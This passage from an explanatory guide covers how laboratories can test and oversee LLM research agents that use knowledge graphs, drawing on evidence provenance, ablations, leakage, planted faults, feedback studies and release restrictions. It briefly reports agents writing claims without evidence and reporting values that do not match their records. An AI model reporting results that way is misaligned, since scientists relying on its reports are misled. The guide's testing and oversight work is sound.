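Nobody has run an experiment, so the estimate should still be 25%. Finding the inference in the graph shouldn't change the odds, because the agent would have drawn it from the three papers whether or not the acid works.

Provenance labels can prevent this. Every link gets one of three labels: *observed* in the laboratory, *reported* in an outside source, or *inferred*. An inferred link also lists the links it came from. In step 2, the software would trace the retrieved link back to Papers 1, 2 and 3, which the agent has already counted, and leave the odds unchanged. The links in steps 3 and 4 would lead back to the same papers.

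The labels need an accompanying rule that an agent may search inferred links for ideas but may not count any inference as support, whether its own or another agent's. The program that adds up the evidence should enforce this rule, since an LLM might not follow an instruction in its prompt. If the laboratory then runs the experiment, the result enters the graph as an observation and can properly change the estimate.

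Labels can get lost when text leaves the graph. If the laboratory publishes the agent's summary in a paper and later imports that paper from PubMed, an inference in the summary could re-enter the graph with the label *reported*. The laboratory should keep a list of its own publications and trace any link drawn from them back to the original data.

### EviGraph's rules for claims

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviGraph*, built a system with rules of this kind for agents that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Its graph contains six types of node: problem, gap in earlier research, hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim. Every claim in the paper needs at least one complete chain:

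hypothesis → *tested by* → experiment → *produces* → finding → *supports* → claim

An LLM inspects the graph for weak nodes, such as an experiment that doesn't test its hypothesis or a finding that conflicts with the data. The system repairs the earliest weak node and regenerates everything that depends on it. If the repair increases the number of weak nodes or breaks a valid chain, the system returns to an earlier version. It writes the paper only when every claim has a valid chain. Otherwise, it reports that the work is incomplete.

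In one test, the research gap was about overcomplicated text classifiers, but the hypothesis was about a different part of the model. The experiment ran without errors, so a system that checked only whether each stage had finished would have missed the mismatch. EviGraph rewrote the hypothesis, then redid the experiment, the finding and the claim.

The system can also reuse graphs from earlier projects to plan new work, but the instructions for its writing agent state that "a prior graph is not evidence for the current run". The agent must not take findings, claims or numbers from old graphs.

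Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research agents on 45 tasks. All three used the same LLM:

| System | Claims traceable to evidence (%) | Reported values that match the records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85 | 87.73 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27.0 | 53.0 |
| NanoResearch | 14.4 | 96.15 |

EviGraph's papers had the most traceable claims, but more than 60% of their claims failed the traceability test, even though the rules require evidence for all of them. Ren and colleagues say the measure is conservative because the LLM that extracts the claims also picks up broad and implicit statements. About one reported value in eight did not match the records, a higher rate than NanoResearch's and a serious problem for results that will go into a graph. LLMs judged the claims. The researchers did not test the system with individual parts removed, so the effect of each rule is unknown.

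A complete chain also doesn't guarantee that the finding is correct. The A-Lab's disputed materials could have passed a check for completeness, since each had a prediction, an experiment and a finding that seemed to support the claim. The chain would also need to require a node that records the best alternative explanation and the test that ruled it out.

### Expert checks of an agent's reports

Kosmos, an agent from the company Edison Scientific, analyses datasets and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes a report that cites code or a paper for each statement. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from its reports. They judged 79.4% to be accurate, but the rate varied with the type of statement:

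| Type of statement | Accurate (%) |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1 |
| Interpretation that combines several results | 57.9 |

Interpretations would be the most useful statements for an agent to reuse as new links, but more than two in five were wrong. Even at the average accuracy of 79.4%, three independent statements have only a 50% chance of all being correct (0.794³). Newer agents may do better, but a laboratory that imports such a report should store the analyses with their code and label the interpretations as inferences, even if an expert agrees with them.

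## Testing the whole system before relying on it

An agent can pass every check on its links, plans and records and still propose no better experiments than its LLM would without the graph. Audits, retraction checks and curation make a graph expensive, so a laboratory needs to know whether the graph makes the agent more reliable than the same LLM with ordinary literature search.

### Comparing the agent with and without its graph

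The clearest evidence comes from an ablation, a comparison of two versions that differ in only one component. *Large Knowledge Model* reports one in which GPT-4o wrote long answers to scientific questions and cited papers for its statements. Both versions worked from the same ten papers per question, but one also received the reasoning graphs of the top three. The scores combine the share of citations that support their statements with the share of statements that have a supporting citation:

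| Version | First question set (%) | Second question set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial literature search | 53.5 | 57.9 |
| The system's own search, no graphs | 53.4 | 56.3 |
| The system's own search, with graphs | 58.7 | 61.4 |

Without the graphs, the system did no better than a commercial search service, so the gain of about five points seems to come from the graphs. However, the version with graphs also had more text to work from, so a stricter test would give the version without them an equal amount of extra text about the same three papers. Even with the graphs, about four in ten citations failed the check.

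The graph made less difference when GPT-5.4 answered exam-style questions:

| Source of information | Chemistry (%) | Medicine (%) | University science problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| Web search | 70.9 | 81.0 | 86.9 |
| Commercial literature search | 72.8 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| Large Knowledge Model | 74.1 | 81.4 | 90.9 |

Most of the improvement came from having any search tool at all. On the medical questions, the system beat the commercial service by one question out of 500. Its makers acknowledge that they calculated no confidence intervals for these comparisons and ran no controlled tests against other graph-based systems. They also update the system continuously, so the same test could give different results next month. None of the tests required the system to propose a hypothesis or an experiment.

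Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026), in *HypoKG*, did test hypotheses. They took 550 paths from enzymes to rare diseases and had six LLMs write a hypothesis for each, with different amounts of information. LLM judges scored the hypotheses on five criteria. One of these was whether the strength of the claim matched the evidence supplied, which three experts also scored for 55 of the paths:

| What the LLM received | Total score, out of 25 | Claim matches evidence, out of 5 | Experts' score for the same criterion |
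|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 12.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Enzyme and disease | 16.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Full path | 15.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Full path, with instructions to assess each step | 15.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The full path made the claims more cautious but lowered the total score. A laboratory that selects hypotheses by overall impression could therefore favour the least supported ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the versions without a path, since they had little evidence for their claims to match. It also included no version with literature search, and nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory.

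Ding and colleagues report that SciToolAgent, whose graph maps software tools instead of scientific facts, reached 94% accuracy on 531 questions, about ten points higher than rival agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and had the same tools. GPT-4o also generated questions, produced the reference answers with the help of one of the rival agents, and judged whether each new answer matched. Three specialists reviewed the questions and reference answers, which reduces the risk that GPT-4o was marking its own mistakes as correct. But Ding and colleagues did not test SciToolAgent with only the graph removed. The system also plans its whole sequence of tools in advance, which may account for some of the ten points.

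Giving an LLM access to a graph doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026), an LLM agent with unrestricted use of graph tools did worse at producing structured hypotheses than a search program with no LLM.

A laboratory can run its own comparison by testing the same LLM alone, with literature search, with the graph, and with both, using the same questions and budget each time. *BioVerge* (2025) describes similar tests, in which an agent could use only articles or only a graph. A fifth test with a scrambled graph would show whether the content of the links matters or any list of scientific terms would work as well.

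### Testing on past discoveries

The easiest way to get hypotheses with known answers is to use past research. The laboratory freezes the graph at a date, such as the end of 2023, asks the agent for hypotheses, and counts how many were confirmed by later papers.

This test counts a true hypothesis as a failure if nobody has tested it, and a false one as a success if a paper wrongly supports it. It also rewards guessing what scientists will study next, which the popularity baseline does well.

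A more serious problem is leakage, where information from after the freeze date reaches the agent. The graph may stop in 2023, but the LLM may have been trained on papers from 2025. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), a study of forecasting, points out that search tools leak too, because their date filters depend on unreliable records. Instructing the LLM to ignore later knowledge doesn't work, because it can't reliably identify when a fact became known. Even the graph can leak if its builders merged nodes or chose relations after the discovery. Rebuilding the graph from the papers available at the freeze date is safer than deleting the newer links.

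A small amount of leakage can change a test's result. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes two copies of one LLM that were trained further on nearly identical text. One copy's text included news-style documents that gave the outcomes of forecasting questions, while the researchers removed those outcomes from the other's. Seeing one such document improved the first copy's forecasting score by about one point, and seeing sixteen improved it by about four. Leakage distorted scores most on the subjects where the model was weakest. If the same is true in science, it will inflate scores most on unfamiliar subjects, where a laboratory most needs a reliable test.

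One way to detect leakage is to break the agent's explanation into claims and find out when each became public. If an explanation that should use only what was public in 2023 relies on a fact first published in 2024, the answer doesn't count. This won't catch an LLM that remembers the discovery but gives only older reasons for it.

Another way is to compare discoveries from before and after the end of the LLM's training data. Suppose an agent gives these results on 80 discoveries, all of them later than the graph's freeze date:

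| | Published before the LLM's training data ended | Published afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with graph | 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| LLM alone | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The LLM alone drops from 20 discoveries in the first column to 4 in the second, which suggests that it remembered many of the earlier discoveries, although the later ones may also have been harder. Its memory hides some of the graph's value in the first column, where the graph adds only four discoveries, compared with eight in the second. The laboratory should base its decision on the second column, and it will need new cases whenever it adopts an LLM with more recent training data.

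### Planting faults

Past discoveries show whether an agent can find good ideas, but not whether the system will stop a bad plan. To test that, the laboratory can plant faults in a copy of the graph, disconnect the robot, and send the resulting plans through all the usual checks:

| Fault | Example | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| False link | "Orbic acid *inhibits* enzyme F", from a paper that found no effect | It rejects the link before a plan uses it |
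| Withdrawn source | A retraction notice for Paper 2 | It suspends the link and finds every plan that used it |
| Scrambled path | True links with the middle nodes in the wrong order | It reports that the path doesn't support a hypothesis |
| Missing fact | A plan that doesn't name the bacterial strain | It asks for the strain |
| Hazardous step | Bleach on acid-treated tubing | It stops the plan |

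The laboratory should record which check caught each fault. If only the final reviewer noticed the bleach, the hazard screen failed, even though the whole system passed. The test should also include plenty of sound plans, so that it measures false alarms.

Okonkwo and colleagues tested whether LLMs use the order of the steps in a path by shuffling the middle nodes of 518 paths and leaving the ends in place. With the first of the two full-path prompts, the average score for matching the claim to the evidence fell from 2.8 to 2.0, so most of the models did use the order. The smallest model, BioMistral-7B, scored almost the same on scrambled and intact paths with the second prompt. The study measured the quality of the hypotheses, but a laboratory also needs to know how often the agent detects a scrambled path and declines to write a hypothesis.

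Agents can also look for faults already in a graph. *BioKGBench* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) collected 225 checks on the Clinical Knowledge Graph, a large biomedical database. Human annotators found 96 errors, including outdated entries, unsupported links and missing links. The study doesn't describe the 225 items as a random sample, so this result can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole graph.

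An agent running on GPT-4 correctly judged 64.5% of the items it had to check against online databases and 61.5% of those it had to check against papers. Guessing would get about half right, and approving everything would get 57% right (129 of 225). With Llama 3 70B, the agent scored only 38.1% and 41.5%, although it chose the right tools more often than with GPT-4. In many of its failures with Llama, the correct answer appeared in the agents' discussion, but they kept talking and never passed it to the user.

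These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. The study still supports testing the whole system, because GPT-4 did much better on the separate skills than on the whole task. It scored 81.8% on looking up facts in the graph and 83.9% on judging claims against papers.

### Testing whether the agent learns from results

In a closed loop, the agent should choose better experiments as results come in. Researchers usually test this by simulation. They take a finished study in which someone has already switched off thousands of genes, let the agent pick a batch of genes, reveal the results, and repeat. A hit is a gene that has the effect the researchers are looking for.

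Gupta and colleagues found that their agents did about as well with shuffled results as with true ones, even when using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one dataset, the Claude agent averaged 59.4 hits with the true results and 57.6 with shuffled ones. Standard statistical methods usually found more hits than agents based on two small open models.

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026), the company's summary of the study, agents picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds and found these average numbers of hits:

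| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Without results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| With results | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Random choice found about 11. The gain from seeing the results was statistically significant only for the newer model. That model did slightly worse with shuffled results than with none, which is good evidence that it was using the results. The older model had trouble following instructions. About 45% of the genes it proposed were not on the list it had to choose from, compared with 9% for the newer one.

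A larger study from the drug company Genentech suggests that feedback helps, but only a little. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, tested LLMs and other methods on 20 gene studies, again with ten rounds of 100 genes:

| Method | Hits, relative to random choice |
|---|---|
| BioBO, a statistical method that starts afresh in each study | 2.6 |
| Genes that were most often hits in earlier studies | 2.9 |
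| Gemini 3.1 Pro without results | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with results | 4.7 |
| AssayFormer, a small model trained on 1,349 earlier studies | 4.8 |
| Gemini for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.7 |

Most of Gemini's success came from its knowledge prior to the first round. Some of that may be leakage, because the 20 studies date from after 2021 and Gemini's training data may have included information about them. AssayFormer started more slowly but made better use of the results, so combining the two worked best.

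*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) tested whether an LLM could improve a program that predicts how mutations affect proteins. After each simulated plate of 96 measurements, the LLM could change the program's settings and the rule for choosing the next plate. Across 36 datasets, the program ranked mutations no better with the LLM's changes than with random changes to its settings, though it was slightly better at finding the top ones. Repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation in the first round, but the experiment was too small to show that the two were equally good.

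These studies differ in their models, tasks and controls, so they don't support a general rule about whether agents learn from feedback. A laboratory can test an agent on one of its own finished projects by comparing how well the agent does with true results and with shuffled ones. If it does no better with the true results, a statistical optimiser should choose the follow-up experiments.

### Comparing hit rates on new experiments

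Only new experiments can test the agent on results that no LLM can have read. The laboratory should use them to compare the agent's choices with those of the laboratory's own experts, a simple algorithm and random choice. Testing random choice is worth the materials because *LLM-guided acquisition improves pathway-specific Perturb-seq design under experimental budgets* reports that common methods for choosing gene experiments often fail to beat it.

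All the groups should have the same total budget, including staff time. Owkin's simulated projects cost about $1.50 each in LLM fees, so the main costs will be experiments and the hours people spend correcting plans. If the agent's plans take twice as long to review, the experts should get extra experiments worth as much as the additional review time. The groups should also choose from the same list of safe candidates, and the people who measure the results shouldn't know which group chose each candidate.

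A hit rate from a handful of experiments is very imprecise. If *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of experiments, an approximate 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For three successes in nine, as with the nine yeast hypotheses, this gives 0.383 ± 0.263, or roughly 12% to 65%. That is far too wide to rank systems. Suppose a rival system had one success in nine. If the two were equally good and had four successes between them, a split at least as uneven as three to one would still occur 58% of the time.

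The number of experiments needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true hit rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Agent's true hit rate | Other method's true hit rate | Experiments per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 33 |
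| 30% | 15% | 118 |
| 30% | 25% | 1,247 |

A laboratory can therefore find out with fairly little testing whether its agent beats random choice, but it may never find out whether the agent is slightly better than a good alternative.

Hits also differ in value. In the Genentech study, picking the genes that had most often been hits before yielded nearly three times as many hits as picking at random. But 99% of them were genes that most cells need to survive, so switching them off affects almost any experiment. An expert who doesn't know which method found each hit should judge how many are both real and useful.

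### A release decision

Suppose the hospital laboratory has a quick test that shows in two days whether a compound reduces film. It gives each method 120 compounds to choose, with these invented results:

| Method | Hits | Hit rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with graph | 36 | 30 | 23–39 |
| Microbiologists | 34 | 28 | 21–37 |
| Same LLM with literature search | 30 | 25 | 18–33 |
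| Popularity baseline | 18 | 15 | 10–22 |
| Random choice | 6 | 5 | 2–10 |

The laboratory wrote down its thresholds before the tests began. The bounds in the table follow from the 3/*n* rule and its equivalent for two errors:

| Measure | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate compared with random choice and the popularity baseline | Clearly higher than both | 30% against 5% and 15% | Yes |
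| Hit rate compared with the same LLM and literature search | Clearly higher | 30% against 25% | No |
| Wrong links among those used in plans | 95% upper bound of 5% | None in 100, so at most 3% | Yes |
| Withdrawn sources that stay in use | None in 60 | None | Yes |
| Planted hazards that the software misses | 95% upper bound of 1% | 2 in 300, so up to 2.1% | No |
| Planted hazards that both the software and the reviewers miss | None in 300 | None | Yes |
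| Safe plans that the software stops | At most 10% | 14 in 200 (7%) | Yes |
| Hits with true results compared with shuffled ones | Clearly more | No clear difference | No |

The laboratory releases the system with restrictions. A person must approve each plan the agent submits. The agent is not allowed to work within pre-approved limits (Level 1 in the approval scheme), because the software, which missed too many hazards, would then be the only check on individual plans. A statistical optimiser chooses the follow-up experiments.

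The agent's lead over literature search is five percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +16, so the laboratory cannot tell from this test whether the graph helps. The graph may still be worth keeping if it lets reviewers find the source passages faster. The laboratory will time 40 reviews with the graph and 40 without it, and will stop maintaining the graph if it saves no time.

Some results would have restricted the system to advice. In that mode the agent can search and suggest ideas, but it has no access to the robots, can't order materials or add links to the graph, and a scientist writes every plan. Any of these would be enough:

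- A planted hazard gets past both the software and the reviewers.
- A withdrawn source stays in use after the nightly check.
- The upper bound for wrong links in plans exceeds 5%.
- The agent causes an accident or a near miss after release. The restriction then lasts until the laboratory has found the cause and repeated the relevant tests.

If the agent were no better than random choice, its advice wouldn't be worth reading either.

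The approval covers one version of the system. These changes require a retest:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New LLM, or new instructions for the old one | All planted faults, the feedback test and a smaller comparison on new experiments |
| New source for the graph, or 10% more links | Audit of links used in plans, and planted false links |
| New relation or new rules for merging nodes | The same, plus scrambled paths |
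| New robot, organism or class of chemicals | Planted hazards, with examples from the new work |
| Nightly retraction updates | None, unless an update fails |

A new LLM needs the most extensive retest because it can change everything the agent does at once. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 turned an agent that gained almost nothing from feedback into one that gained a lot, and the reverse is equally possible. A provider may also update a model without changing its name. When Gupta and colleagues reran a published agent with its public code, it found 31.6 hits in one dataset, compared with the 60.7 originally reported. They suspect that updates to the LLM were partly responsible.

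The laboratory should therefore use a fixed version of the LLM if the provider offers one. It should also run the same 50 test cases every week and investigate any sudden change in the answers. When a new version arrives, the laboratory should keep using the old one until the new one has passed.
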